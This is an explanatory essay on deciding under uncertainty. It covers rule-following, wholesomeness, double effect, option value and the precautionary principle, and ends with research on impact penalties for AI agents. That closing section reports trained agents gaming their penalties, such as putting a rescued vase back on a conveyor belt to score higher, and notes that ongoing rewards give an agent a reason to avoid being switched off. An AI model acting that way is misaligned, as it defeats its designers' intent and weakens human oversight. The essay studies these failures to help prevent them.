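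Rules save time, and people have often tested them in many cases. They also protect an agent from making mistaken exceptions. Take the rule "don't delete other people's files without asking", and suppose following it is wrong in 50 cases out of 1,000. An agent recognises 90 per cent of these exceptions but also wrongly sees one in 10 per cent of the other 950 cases. It will break the rule 45 times when it should and 95 times when it shouldn't. About two-thirds of its exceptions are mistakes, even though its judgement is right 90 per cent of the time. It would do better to always follow the rule, unless a justified exception gains more than about twice what an unjustified one loses.

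Burch-Brown's argument that certain patterns of action have better consequences on average applies to character traits as well as rules. An honest person doesn't consider in each conversation whether a lie would have better consequences, so they will sometimes tell a truth that does harm. Someone who did consider it each time might avoid those harms, but would also tell many lies that only seemed justified.

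A rule sometimes gives a clearly wrong answer. Suppose that at 3 a.m. a faulty program is filling a hospital's server with error messages. In ten minutes the disk will be full and doctors will lose access to patients' records. An AI agent could delete the file of error messages, but it belongs to an engineer who isn't answering the phone, so under the rule the agent must wait.

If the rule exists to prevent harm, the agent seems to have little reason to obey it here. But an exception for every case where breaking the rule would have better consequences would require the agent to calculate those consequences each time, and it would again make mistaken exceptions. A narrower exception could depend on facts that the agent can check. For example, the rule could let the agent delete a file without permission if an alarm shows that a critical system is about to fail, the owner can't be reached,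 and the file contains only automatic error messages. This solves the hospital's problem without letting the agent break the rule whenever it expects to do good. Nobody will anticipate every case that needs an exception, so the agent will sometimes do the wrong thing by following a good procedure.

The forum post *Why expect "heuristics" to be robust to unknown unknowns?* questions whether simple rules cope well with outcomes nobody has thought of. One argument for them is the bias–variance trade-off. A simple method may be wrong in a consistent way (bias), while a complex one may give very different answers depending on accidents in the data (variance). With little data, the simple method can have the smaller total error. This is why the agent in the table that ignored its estimate did better than the one that took it at face value.

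According to the post, this argument doesn't help when the agent's model leaves out something important. Another argument for heuristics is that common-sense moral rules have often led to unexpectedly good outcomes. But even if these rules have worked well on a small scale, they may not work well over the whole future.

This is a strong objection to the claim that following simple rules will make the distant future go better. Like DiGiovanni's argument, it is much weaker against local aims, such as keeping a company's files safe.

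### Acting wholesomely

An agent may notice considerations that it can neither measure nor cover with a rule. In 2024 Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote three essays about how to take these into account, beginning with *Acting Wholesomely*. He wrote them after reflecting on major mistakes in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find out how to do the most good.

Cotton-Barratt describes acting wholesomely as considering all of one's surroundings and playing a good part in them without causing needless friction. He takes the idea partly from the architect Christopher Alexander. A building can suit its neighbours in one position and clash with them in another, so judging it requires looking at its surroundings too. One of his examples of unwholesome behaviour is an employer creating a false sense of urgency to get a candidate to accept a job. The employer may hire the person they want,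 but the candidate has to make an important decision under stress.

He advises thinking about a choice from various angles and then doing what feels wholesome. He doesn't object to explicit reasoning about consequences, but thinks it is usually a mistake to make the final decision by trying to calculate the best option. A vague sense that something is wrong can alert people to a problem before they can say what it is. He regards this as the skill of having intuitions that match the judgement one would reach with more information and a lot of time to think. He says he doesn't really know how to train it, but suggests taking time over a decision, because stress can mask subtler feelings.

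Cotton-Barratt mainly wants to stop people from ignoring the harm their actions cause. Suppose a manager misleads a colleague to help an important project, and the benefits outweigh the harm. If the manager remembers this only as "the right thing to do", they may forget the harm and mislead people again when it isn't justified. Cotton-Barratt thinks that asking "what is wholesome?" makes this less likely than asking "what is right?", because an action can seem right overall while parts of it still feel unwholesome.

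He also had in mind Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor to effective altruist causes, whom a jury convicted of fraud in 2023 after his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed. In the comments on his essay, Cotton-Barratt says he finds it hard to imagine Bankman-Fried making the same mistakes while trying to act wholesomely. This is a guess about one person, and someone who can convince himself that a fraud is justified might also convince himself that it feels wholesome.

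Cotton-Barratt concedes that his approach has drawbacks. Looking for hidden problems takes time, and sometimes it is better to move on. No system that achieves anything is completely wholesome, so people must sometimes accept a harm. He thinks they should acknowledge the harm and regret not having found a better way. He also accepts that too much emphasis on wholesomeness could stifle visionaries or seem sanctimonious, and that people might get less work done.

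One reader asked whether wholesomeness was just consequentialism "with more vibes and less numbers", and also found it hard to distinguish from virtue ethics, the view that puts good character at the centre of morality. Cotton-Barratt partly agreed. He replied that the feelings help track things that aren't harmful in themselves but make later harm more likely. He also gives extra weight to avoiding harm to the people and things one deals with directly, as a sensible way of dividing responsibility between agents. But he doesn't say how much weight, and he acknowledges that the idea doesn't settle how to trade off one unwholesome effect against another.

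Another reader pointed out that the fight to abolish slavery caused much conflict and that protests aren't wholesome. Cotton-Barratt agrees that revolutionary action is sometimes necessary, but wants people to first consider what is unwholesome about it. He points to the Cultural Revolution as a case where people convinced they were right did terrible harm. His answer shows that wholesomeness doesn't require people to leave things as they are, but it gives them little help in deciding whether a particular revolution is justified.

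Readers also objected that nobody can pay attention to a whole system, because there is no end to the things one could consider. Cotton-Barratt answered that he meant an honest attempt that stops at a reasonable point and doesn't exclude any important area. An agent can follow this advice, but still has to judge when it is reasonable to stop and which areas are important.

A more precise way to judge an action as a whole is to watch for considerations that one feels pressure to ignore altogether. Suppose a manager has to tell a colleague that their work was useless. The project matters more than the colleague's feelings, so the manager may stop thinking about those feelings at all. Thinking about them probably wouldn't change the decision to tell the colleague, but it might lead the manager to do it in private, which wouldn't harm the project. This check can improve an action even when the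 manager doesn't know how to measure the colleague's distress.

### Common sense for small decisions, calculation for large ones

A related proposal is that people should by default rely on common-sense ideas of goodness, such as honesty, patience and kindness, without working out the wider effects. They would save explicit calculation for the few decisions likely to matter most, such as which career to choose or where to give money. Common sense is less useful for these decisions because it isn't very sensitive to scale. People relying on it approve of helping a hundred people and of helping a thousand, but they don't treat the second as ten times better.

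The proposal makes good use of limited time. If an hour of analysis improves a decision's result by 5 per cent of the amount at stake, the hour is worth £500 for a £10,000 donation but only 50p for a £10 lunch.

Cotton-Barratt would still make the final choice in large decisions by overall feeling, whereas this proposal relies on calculation where mistakes would do the most harm. One safeguard is to explain the result afterwards in ordinary moral terms. Giving money where it will help the most people is easy to defend in those terms, but if the calculation recommends deceiving people "just this once", the difficulty of defending that is a reason to go back and look for an error.

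It can also be hard to tell which decisions are large. Deleting an old folder may seem minor but cause a payroll program to fail. Everyday habits can have large effects too. For example, someone who never questions common sense about food may never ask how much the suffering of farm animals matters. The default therefore needs occasional review.

### Intended and merely foreseen harms

None of these approaches settles whether it matters that an agent intended a harm. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that people may kill an attacker in self-defence if they intend only to save their own lives and use no more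 force than they need. Joseph Mangan's version of 1949 sets four conditions:

1. The action is good in itself, or at least morally neutral.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
4. The reason for allowing the bad effect is serious enough to justify it.

The standard example of the doctrine of double effect compares two bomber pilots. One bombs civilians to break the enemy's morale. The other bombs a military target, knowing that the same number of civilians nearby will die. Under the doctrine, the first pilot acts wrongly because the deaths are his means, while the second may act permissibly.

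The doctrine doesn't excuse every harm an agent foresees but doesn't intend. A doctor can't justify giving a lethal dose of morphine for kidney stones by saying the aim was only to relieve pain. The philosopher Michael Walzer adds that agents must try to minimise the harm, even if this means taking more risk themselves or giving up some of the benefit. A pilot who could spare civilians by flying lower might therefore have to do so.

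Consequentialists reply that the two pilots' intentions make no difference to whether the raids are permissible, because only an action's consequences, or its foreseeable ones, determine that. Two raids that kill the same number of people and bring the same military benefit are equally right or wrong. A consequentialist can still care about intentions because they help to predict what people will do. If the civilians move to a shelter, the first pilot has a reason to bomb the shelter and the second doesn't. The intention then matters for judging the pilot's policy or character, even if not for judging this raid. Some non-consequentialists take a similar view. T. M. Scanlon, for example, holds that an intention can reveal what was wrong with an agent's reasoning without making an otherwise permissible act wrong.

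It can also be hard to say what an agent intends. Suppose someone diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a track where it kills one. Most people would call the death a side effect. If the person diverts it to save a rare wildflower instead, people may be more inclined to call the killing intended, though the death is no more useful to the plan than before. Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. If people decide what was intended partly by judging whether the action was wrong, they can't use the intention as independent evidence that it was wrong.

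Even the idea that a rational agent can foresee an important side effect without intending it raises a puzzle. Rozeboom (2015), in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, sets out three plausible claims that can't all be true:

- **Rational side effects:** a fully rational agent can foresee an important side effect of its action without intending it.
- **Holistic decisions:** if a fully rational agent considers an important side effect and then decides to act, it also decides to bring about that side effect.
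- **From decision to intention:** an agent intends to do whatever it decides to do.

Suppose a father can't both attend a job interview and collect his child from school. He decides to go to the interview but can't bring himself to choose to leave the child at school, so he treats that as something that will merely happen. Rozeboom argues that the father hasn't fully settled what to do. To settle it, he must become willing to accept the cost, not just predict it. This supports the claim that decisions are holistic, meaning that to decide on an action is to decide on its costs too.

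Rozeboom therefore rejects the claim that agents intend everything they decide. He argues that an agent considering an action already has a conditional intention to do it for a certain purpose if it decides to do it. For example, a woman considers asking her boss for a day off to watch her son march in a parade. She knows that her request would also distract the boss from her colleagues' poor work, and she might even be glad of that, but it isn't her purpose in asking. If she decides to ask, her decision includes the distraction, but she intends only to ask so that she can see the parade.

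If Rozeboom is right, an agent can't deny responsibility for a side effect that it considered and accepted, because the side effect was part of its decision. The father ignores a bad effect of his own choice, which is the mistake Cotton-Barratt warns about. An agent has to justify both intended and unintended harms, though this leaves open whether unintended ones are easier to justify.

### A charity with bad news

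Suppose a charity has installed water filters in 50 villages. A few days before its annual appeal, the manager learns that most of the filters have stopped working. She expects that publishing this now would cost a new and better programme £200,000 in donations. She thinks that if she keeps quiet, there is a 10 per cent chance that donors will find out, which would cost £1 million.

If she adds up these effects, keeping quiet has an expected cost of £100,000, so it is better than publishing. But the answer changes if the chance of discovery is above 20 per cent, and she has a motive to underestimate it. It also changes if a scandal would cost other charities £2 million as well, because counting that loss raises the expected cost of keeping quiet to £300,000.

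Hiding one failure can look worthwhile, but if the manager judges hiding failures as a policy, even her original estimates favour publishing at once. Suppose she faces the same choice every year for ten years. Publishing every time would cost £2 million. If she hides every failure, there is a 65 per cent chance that donors find out at least once. If the first discovery led them to uncover the habit, and the charity lost £5 million as a result, the expected cost of hiding would be about £3.3 million. The doctrine of double effect suggests a similar objection to hiding failures. By keeping quiet, the manager would use the donors' ignorance as a means of raising money, whereas the lost donations would be only a side effect of publishing.

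If she tries to consider everything, she may notice that people in the villages are still drinking the water. She could warn them today, postpone the appeal for a month, and publish the test results together with a plan for repairs. A complete count of the effects would have included them, but she had thought of the problem as one about donations. A rule requiring her to publish bad results wouldn't have helped the villagers much either, since she could have followed it by posting a report on the charity's website.

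She might equally have overlooked the villagers. Donors can check whether the charity publishes its test results on time, but not how carefully she thought about the decision.

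## When is caution worth what it costs?

The charity manager who postpones her appeal for a month gives up a month of donations in exchange for time to plan repairs. Caution usually involves giving up some benefit like this. Whether it is worthwhile depends partly on whether the effects an agent can't foresee tend to be bad, because if they do, the agent should expect any action to turn out worse than its foreseeable effects suggest.

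### Are unforeseen effects bad on average?

One argument that unintended effects tend to be harmful is that few arrangements of a system's parts work. The parts of a watch can be put together in many ways, and in nearly all of them the watch doesn't tell the time. An agent chooses an action for the effect it wants, but the effects it hasn't thought of change their surroundings more or less at random.

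Suppose every setting on a server has ten possible values, of which two work. Something changes one setting at random to a different value:

| Settings that work before the change | Chance that the change does harm | Chance that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| All | 89% | 0% |
| Half | 44% | 11% |
| One in five | 18% | 18% |

You would expect one in five if somebody had picked all the settings at random, and on that server a blind change is as likely to help as to harm. So blind changes are bad to the extent that a system already works better than chance, and they risk less in a system that is already failing. Living bodies, ecosystems and old payroll programs all work better than chance because evolution or repair has removed many of the arrangements that failed.

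In a reader's comment on a 2024 Econlib post, Richard Fulmer applied the argument from rarity to government. He reasoned that chess allows more than 318 billion ways of playing the first four moves on each side, and society is far more complicated, so officials are very unlikely to improve it by accident. Another reader replied that some policies have clearly worked. Both claims can be true, because officials don't pick policies at random, and the argument applies only to the effects they didn't consider.

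In *The Thing*, the English writer G. K. Chesterton (1929) turned a similar thought into a rule. A reformer finds a fence across a road and wants to remove it because he sees no use for it. Chesterton tells him to "go away and think", and says he may let him destroy the fence once the reformer can explain what it is for. The rule requires research but doesn't forbid change. It makes sense because somebody took the trouble to build the fence, and the reformer may see no use for it only because he doesn't know enough.

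How far the rule applies depends on how the thing came to be there. People build fences on purpose, but old folders pile up because nobody deletes them, so a folder's existence is weak evidence that someone needs it. If a program opened the folder last month, that is much stronger evidence. And if everyone who knew a fence's purpose has died or left, the rule, taken literally, would protect the fence forever, however much trouble it caused. The reformer might then do better to open one section and see what comes through.

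### The appeal of perverse effects

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988) that people allege unexpected harm far more often than it occurs. He focused on the "perverse effect", where a policy produces the opposite of what its supporters wanted. In 1833 Edward Bulwer-Lytton wrote that England's Poor Laws, which were meant to relieve distress, had created it. In 1984 Charles Murray wrote that Americans had tried to provide more for the poor and "produced more poor instead".

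The similarity doesn't prove either of them wrong, and Hirschman didn't try to settle whether they were. But an argument that critics bring against almost every reform is poor evidence against any particular one. Most local accounts held that Colombia's 1936 land reform law had backfired, because landowners responded by evicting the tenants it was supposed to help. Hirschman reviewed the historical record and concluded that the law had achieved several useful things.

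Hirschman gives several reasons to think perverse effects are uncommon. Some surprises are welcome, but people pay them less attention because they create no urgent problem. (A manager who commented on the Econlib post adds that people tend to claim good surprises as part of the plan.) Some policies have few side effects. Hardly anyone, for example, would blind themselves to qualify for a disability benefit. When a side effect does work against a policy, it usually cancels only part of the policy's benefit. Seat belts may cause some accidents by making some drivers careless, but Hirschman thought they were quite unlikely to increase the total number of fatal accidents.

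He also argues that governments make policy in small, repeated steps, so they can notice when a step backfires and correct it. This argument is less convincing for an action that happens once or can't be undone. Australian farmers soon noticed the damage from Austin's rabbits, but by then the rabbits had spread.

The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman objects that Hirschman assumes what he needs to prove. Saying that policies backfire only occasionally requires counting their successes and failures, which Friedman doubts anyone can do reliably. According to the Econlib post, he also holds that officials who don't know whether surprises tend to be good or bad are acting on hope instead of knowledge.

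Friedman's doubt about tallies is reasonable when the effects spread through a whole society over decades. It is much weaker for seat belts, because we can count road deaths. His other point shows that officials can't claim to know all the effects of a policy, but it doesn't show that they should leave things alone. If officials really can't tell whether the surprises will be good or bad on balance, the surprises give them no reason to act or not to act, and they can still judge the policy by the effects they foresee.

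The answer depends on the environment. Unforeseen effects tend to be bad when an action disturbs something whose parts fit closely together, such as a running computer system. They are more mixed when they come from people responding to a change in ways that suit themselves. Smith's traders served the public by doing this, while the cobra breeders made the snake problem worse. Greaves's argument still applies to random effects on the distant future, such as which children people conceive, so an agent has no reason to expect those effects to be bad overall.

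### Option value

Caution can be worthwhile even when good and bad surprises are equally likely. The economists Arrow and Fisher showed this in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) for the choice between developing a wilderness and preserving it, when development cannot be reversed and people will later learn more about the land's value. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year and called it the "irreversibility effect".

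An invented example shows how it works. A government can dam a valley now, or decide again in ten years. The dam is worth 6 in each of two decades, and nobody can restore the valley afterwards. Left alone, the valley is worth 4 in the first decade. In the second it will be worth either 1 or 13, with equal probability, and the government will learn which before it has to decide again. It has three plans:

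- Build now, which is worth 6 + 6 = 12.
- Keep the valley for both decades, which is worth 4 + 7 = 11 on average.
- Wait, then build only if the valley turns out to be worth 1. This is worth 4 + ½ × 6 + ½ × 13 = 13.5.

A government that overlooks the fact that it will learn something later compares only the first two plans and builds the dam. Taking that into account leads it to wait, because building now has the added disadvantage of giving up the chance to use the information.

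The government in the example does better by waiting even though it cares only about averages, so the case for waiting doesn't depend on disliking risk. People who dislike risk will accept a slightly higher average loss to avoid the chance of a large one. Most people, for example, would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1 per cent chance of losing $1,980, although the average loss from the gamble is only $19.80.

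Economists measure the effect in two ways that are easy to confuse. Arrow and Fisher's version, usually called quasi-option value, is what learning adds to the value of keeping the valley for now, or 13.5 − 11 = 2.5. The version investors use, from work by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, is closer to the advantage of waiting over building now, or 13.5 − 12 = 1.5. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) sets out the exact relation between them. A positive quasi-option value isn't enough to justify waiting. If the dam were worth 7 a decade, building now would be worth 14 and waiting would be worth 4 + ½ × 7 + ½ × 13 = 14, so the government could do either. If the dam were worth any more than that, the government should build at once.

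The OECD says quasi-option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. It also points out that the costs of a policy can be irreversible. A company that buys equipment with only one use, such as a filter made for a particular chimney, can't get its money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless. Option value can therefore be a reason to delay a precaution as well as a dam.

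### What an answer is worth

The agent on the shared server can ask for information, so it may not have to wait for it. Suppose it knows that the probability *p* that someone needs the old files is 1 per cent. Deleting them is then worth 10 − 1000 × 0.01 = 0, the same as leaving them alone, and archiving them is worth 8 − 20 × 0.01 = 7.8.

Now suppose the agent can find out for certain from a user whether anyone needs the files, without losing anything by asking. There is a 99 per cent chance that nobody needs them, in which case the agent deletes them and gains 10. If somebody does need them, the agent leaves them alone and gains 0. The expected gain from acting on the answer is 0.99 × 10 = 9.9.

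How much the agent should give up for the answer depends on what it would otherwise do. If it can't archive the files, its best alternative is worth 0, so the answer is worth 9.9. If it can, its best alternative is worth 7.8, so the answer is worth only 9.9 − 7.8 = 2.1. Being able to undo an action and knowing its effects in advance can partly substitute for each other, because both protect the agent from the same mistake.

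| Probability that someone needs the files | Value of asking if archiving is impossible | Value of asking if archiving is possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1% | 9.9 | 2.1 |
| 5% | 9.5 | 2.5 |

In the top row, archiving makes no difference because the agent would delete the files anyway. Without an archive, asking is worth most at exactly 1 per cent, where deleting the files and leaving them are equally good. An answer is valuable when it might change the decision, and is most likely to be very valuable when the choice is close and the stakes are high.

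Real answers are less reliable. A user who has never heard of the payroll program, for example, will overlook it every time. Suppose the user never raises a false alarm but overlooks 10 per cent of the cases where someone needs the files. Asking and then deleting is now worth 9.9 − 9.9 × 0.1 = 8.91, so with an archive available the question is worth 1.11 instead of 2.1. If the user overlooks more than about 20 per cent of such cases, the agent should archive the files even when the user says that nobody needs them.

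### The precautionary principle

All these calculations need probabilities, but many laws and treaties deal with cases where nobody has good ones. Those laws and treaties often rely on the precautionary principle, the idea that it is better to be safe than sorry. The best-known statements of the principle vary widely in strength.

The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, contains a weak version of the precautionary principle. It says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, goes further by covering any threat of harm to health or the environment and putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The strongest versions forbid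 an activity if its worst case is serious and there is even slight doubt about its safety.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts the weak version but regards it as a truism. It still has some content, because not everyone accepts it. In a poll he mentions, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until we are sure it is a problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* also points to past cases, such as asbestos, in which a lack of proof delayed regulation until severe harm had occurred.

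Sunstein objects that the strong version rules out every option, including doing nothing. Banning nuclear power would probably make countries burn more coal, which also endangers health and the climate. Many substitutes for asbestos can cause cancer too. When the American government considered a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water, estimates of the lives it would save each year ranged from 5 to 112, at a cost of over $200 million. But the head of the Environmental Protection Agency warned that the expense could close local water companies and leave people drinking from private wells containing even more arsenic. A principle that forbids any action with a possible health risk would forbid both the strict limit and the loose one.

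Sunstein thinks people still find the strong version helpful because they look at only some of the risks. They feel losses more strongly than missed gains, assume that nature is safer than technology, and overlook how the rest of a system will respond to a regulation.

Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that Sunstein attacks a version few people hold. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his argument assumes that any risk triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and not acting are usually about equal. But most versions require a severe threat, and a 2001 collection of case studies found that regulating too late often did much more harm than regulating earlier would have. The collection's purpose was to draw lessons from late responses, however, so it can't show how often early warnings are false.

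In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, the legal scholar Noah Sachs (2011) defends the reversed burden of proof because it makes firms research the risks of what they sell. A chemical company can test its own product more cheaply than its neighbours can, but it has little reason to look for risks if it may sell the product until somebody else finds them. The defence works best where research can settle the question within a reasonable time, because otherwise the burden of proof amounts to a ban.

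### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2004) gives a different answer to the charge of paralysis, which is to restrict the principle to cases where it makes sense. His fuller account, *A core precautionary principle* (2006), tells an agent to pick the option whose worst case is best, the maximin rule, but only under four conditions:

1. The agent can't find out how likely the outcomes are, or has only very unreliable estimates.
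2. It cares relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options it would reject have unacceptable possible outcomes.
4. The outcomes it considers are realistic.

The last condition means that the agent doesn't have to guard against every disaster somebody can imagine. Jeroen Hopster, who also defends a version of the principle, writes that everyone working on it seems to agree on this point, though it is hard to say which possibilities are realistic.

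Gardiner argues that climate change meets the conditions. Some possible outcomes are catastrophic, and in 2004 nobody had reliable probabilities for abrupt changes. He also quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who said that if cutting emissions reduced American income by 2 per cent forever, income per person would double by 2062 instead of 2060. Someone who sees the cost this way may well care little about avoiding it, but a country still trying to escape poverty may care a lot more.

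The restriction avoids paralysis. If every option might lead to something unacceptable, as people may believe about both nuclear power and coal, no option guarantees an acceptable minimum, so the conditions aren't met. The principle then gives no guidance, and the agent needs another way to choose. The disk example with *p* at 1 per cent fails the first condition, because the agent knows the probability. If the folder held the only copy of patients' records, the odds were unknown and the server had plenty of free space, all four conditions would hold, and the agent should leave the folder alone.

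Greg Bognar argues that this version is redundant, because treating unknown probabilities as equal and maximising expected value gives the same verdicts in the cases it covers. *There is no core to precaution* argues that no single rule could capture what careful people do, and describes a handful of precautionary practices in navigation that fit our intuitions better. The second criticism seems right about practice. A captain in fog might slow down, post a lookout and sound the horn, and none of these amounts to choosing the voyage with the best worst case.

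### What doing nothing costs

Leaving the files alone has had a value of 0 so far, which assumes that nothing happens if the disk stays as full as it is. Suppose instead that there is a 10 per cent chance that the full disk will crash the server, causing a loss of 200, and that freeing the space would prevent it. Leaving the files alone now has an expected value of −20. If the agent can't archive them, deleting them is better than leaving them whenever *p* is below 3 per cent, up from 1 per cent before. The threshold rises, even though the files are the same, because the agent now counts the effects of leaving things as they are.

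Waiting for an answer also reduces the benefit of asking. If each day of delay loses 1 unit of value, the agent that can archive the files should wait no more than two days for an answer that removes all doubt, because that answer is worth 2.1 units. Without an archive, the answer would be worth enough to justify waiting up to nine days.

Missed benefits are easier to ignore than harms because we often can't tell who missed them. A patient harmed by a badly tested drug can complain to the regulator, but someone who dies before a good drug reaches the market usually can't know that it would have helped. Sunstein makes a similar point about genetically modified crops such as "golden rice", which might improve the diet of people in poor countries. He argues that a ban could also cause deaths, though he doesn't claim that the benefits of these crops outweigh the risks.

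Precautions can also do direct harm. After the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident, the Soviet Union moved 400,000 people away from the fallout. The physician Maurice Tubiana thought the authorities should have weighed the radiation people would avoid against the anxiety, depression and suicides the move could cause.

England's New Poor Law of 1834 is an older example. Its supporters believed that generous relief encouraged idleness, so they limited relief to workhouses that were unpleasant enough to deter applicants. The workhouses separated families and made inmates wear special clothes. Within a few years, people had rioted against the law and Dickens had criticized it in *Oliver Twist*. Hirschman concludes that the attempt to prevent one supposed side effect of relief caused harms that could be worse than the idleness.

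### Acting, testing, asking and abstaining

An agent should act without waiting for more information when it can easily undo the likely harms, or when the harm from delay would outweigh the benefit of anything it could learn. For example, archiving a folder without asking is reasonable if an answer would take a week. An action that can't be undone requires better evidence that harm is unlikely, unless the alternative would be very harmful, such as a hospital losing access to its records.

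Testing on a small scale works when the agent can learn about the rest of the cases from a few of them. Suppose there are 100 old folders, and a 1 per cent chance that a single program reads all of them. Deleting all 100 at once has an expected value of 0. The agent could instead delete one, wait to see whether anything breaks, and delete the other 99 if nothing does. It would gain 1,000 with a probability of 99 per cent and lose 990 with a probability of 1 per cent, for an expected value of 980.1. Archiving them all is worth less, at 780.

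If each folder had its own separate 1 per cent chance of being needed, the agent would learn almost nothing about the others by deleting one. A test is also useful only if the harm appears before the test ends. If the program has only a 50 per cent chance of reading the deleted folder during the test, the value of the plan falls to about 490, and archiving is better. Testing is better than archiving here only if the chance of noticing a problem is above 80 per cent, so a week's test would be no use if the folders were needed by a payroll program that runs once a year.

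Tests also change the argument for waiting. In the dam example, the government learns the valley's value whether or not it builds anything. If it could learn only by building something, a small dam on a side stream might be the best plan. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some standard results about option value need changing once an agent can develop part of an area instead of all or none of it.

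Asking is best when somebody else knows something the agent doesn't, the action is hard to reverse, and the answer could change what the agent does. Stronger evidence of harm can also justify a stronger precaution. Sunstein suggests that weak evidence might justify more research, stronger evidence a public warning, and still stronger evidence regulation. Similarly, an agent on a server could first check the log to see when a program last opened a folder, and ask the owner only if the log is inconclusive.

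Abstaining makes sense when the possible harm is grave and permanent, the agent can't test or ask in time, and the benefit of acting is small by comparison. Doing nothing must also be tolerable. It isn't when the hospital's disk is ten minutes from full, so the agent has to look for the least harmful way to free space.

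## Can an artificial agent be trained to avoid side effects it was never told about?

The agent on the shared server can weigh the loss of a file only if its goal counts that loss. In reinforcement learning, developers express the goal as a reward. This reward is a proxy objective, meaning a measurable goal that matches only part of what they want. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands on the quickest route, the robot will probably knock it over, because breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward and going around would take longer, even if only slightly.

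The developers could penalise the robot for breaking vases, but it could also damage the walls or short out an electrical socket, and nobody can list every kind of damage. Amodei and colleagues thought a general remedy might exist, because many side effects, such as knocking over furniture, are bad whatever the task. One of their suggestions was to penalise the agent for changing its surroundings.

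*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tests this on a gridworld, a small board on which the agent moves one cell at a time. The agent gains 50 points for reaching a goal cell and loses 1 for every step, and a box blocks the way. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it can't be moved out again. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, and from there it can be pushed back. A second score, which the agent never sees, deducts 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for a box against a wall. The two standard learning agents in the study became good at collecting the visible reward but did badly on the hidden score, as expected, since the visible reward didn't depend on where the box ended up.

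### Reward minus a penalty

An impact penalty is a term that lowers an agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent changes the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

*r* − *β* × *d*(*s*; *s*′).

Here *r* is the task reward, *s* is the current state of the world, and *s*′ is the baseline state used to judge the agent's effects. The function *d* measures how far *s* deviates from *s*′, and *β* sets how much that deviation counts against the task reward.

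A penalty is more flexible than a ban. An agent forbidden to do anything irreversible can't make an omelette, because it can't break eggs. With a suitable *β*, the penalty is small enough that the agent will still break eggs to make an omelette, but large enough that it won't walk through a vase to save a few seconds.

Developers still have to choose the baseline and the measure of deviation, and a bad choice of either can make an agent do something it would not have done without the penalty.

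### Choosing a baseline

The obvious baseline is the **starting state**, the world as it was when the agent began, but using it also penalises the agent for changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a gridworld where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent can lower its penalty by taking the dish off the belt before the customer gets it. Agents trained with two otherwise successful penalties took the dish. On the server, such an agent would have a reason to stop staff from deleting their own files.

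The **inaction** baseline is the state the world would be in by now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. This baseline causes a problem when the agent's task is to prevent something. In another test, a vase will break when it reaches the end of a moving belt, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for taking it off. The vase is broken in the inaction baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. If the penalty for this deviation is 1 per step, the agent loses 19 over the rest of a 20-step episode by saving the vase. It scores higher if it takes the vase off, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt. Agents with most versions of the penalty learned to do this.

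*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the **stepwise inaction** baseline, which is the state the world would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent receives one penalty for taking the vase off the belt. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase where it is, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

| Baseline | The world as it would be if... | Typical failure |
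|---|---|---|
| Starting state | nothing had changed since the start | Stops other people's legitimate changes |
| Inaction | the agent had never acted | Undoes the good it was asked to do |
| Stepwise inaction | the agent had skipped its latest action | Leaves delayed harm in place |

Stepwise inaction can miss delayed effects. Suppose an agent drops a vase from a tall building. One step later the vase is still intact, and by the time it hits the ground, it would have broken regardless of the agent's latest action, so the agent is never penalized. The usual fix is to simulate the future twice, once after the action and once after skipping it, with the agent doing nothing from then on in both cases. The agent is then penalized for the broken vase as soon as it drops it.

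*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a case that this repair misses. An agent has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The simulation penalizes the agent for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, because doing nothing afterwards would leave the door open. Once the agent is outside, the vase breaks by default, so closing the door doesn't cancel the earlier penalty. If the measure of deviation counts improvements as well as losses, closing the door adds another penalty.

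We want the agent to close the door but not to put the rescued vase back on the belt, although both would undo its own effects. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, attribute the difference to the agent's purpose. Opening the door was only a means of getting to the shop, whereas saving the vase was the purpose of the task. None of the three baselines includes this distinction. The 2020 paper suggests going back to the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that some tasks have no end point, that a large enough reward would make the agent ignore other side effects, and that an agent that keeps receiving rewards has a reason to avoid being switched off.

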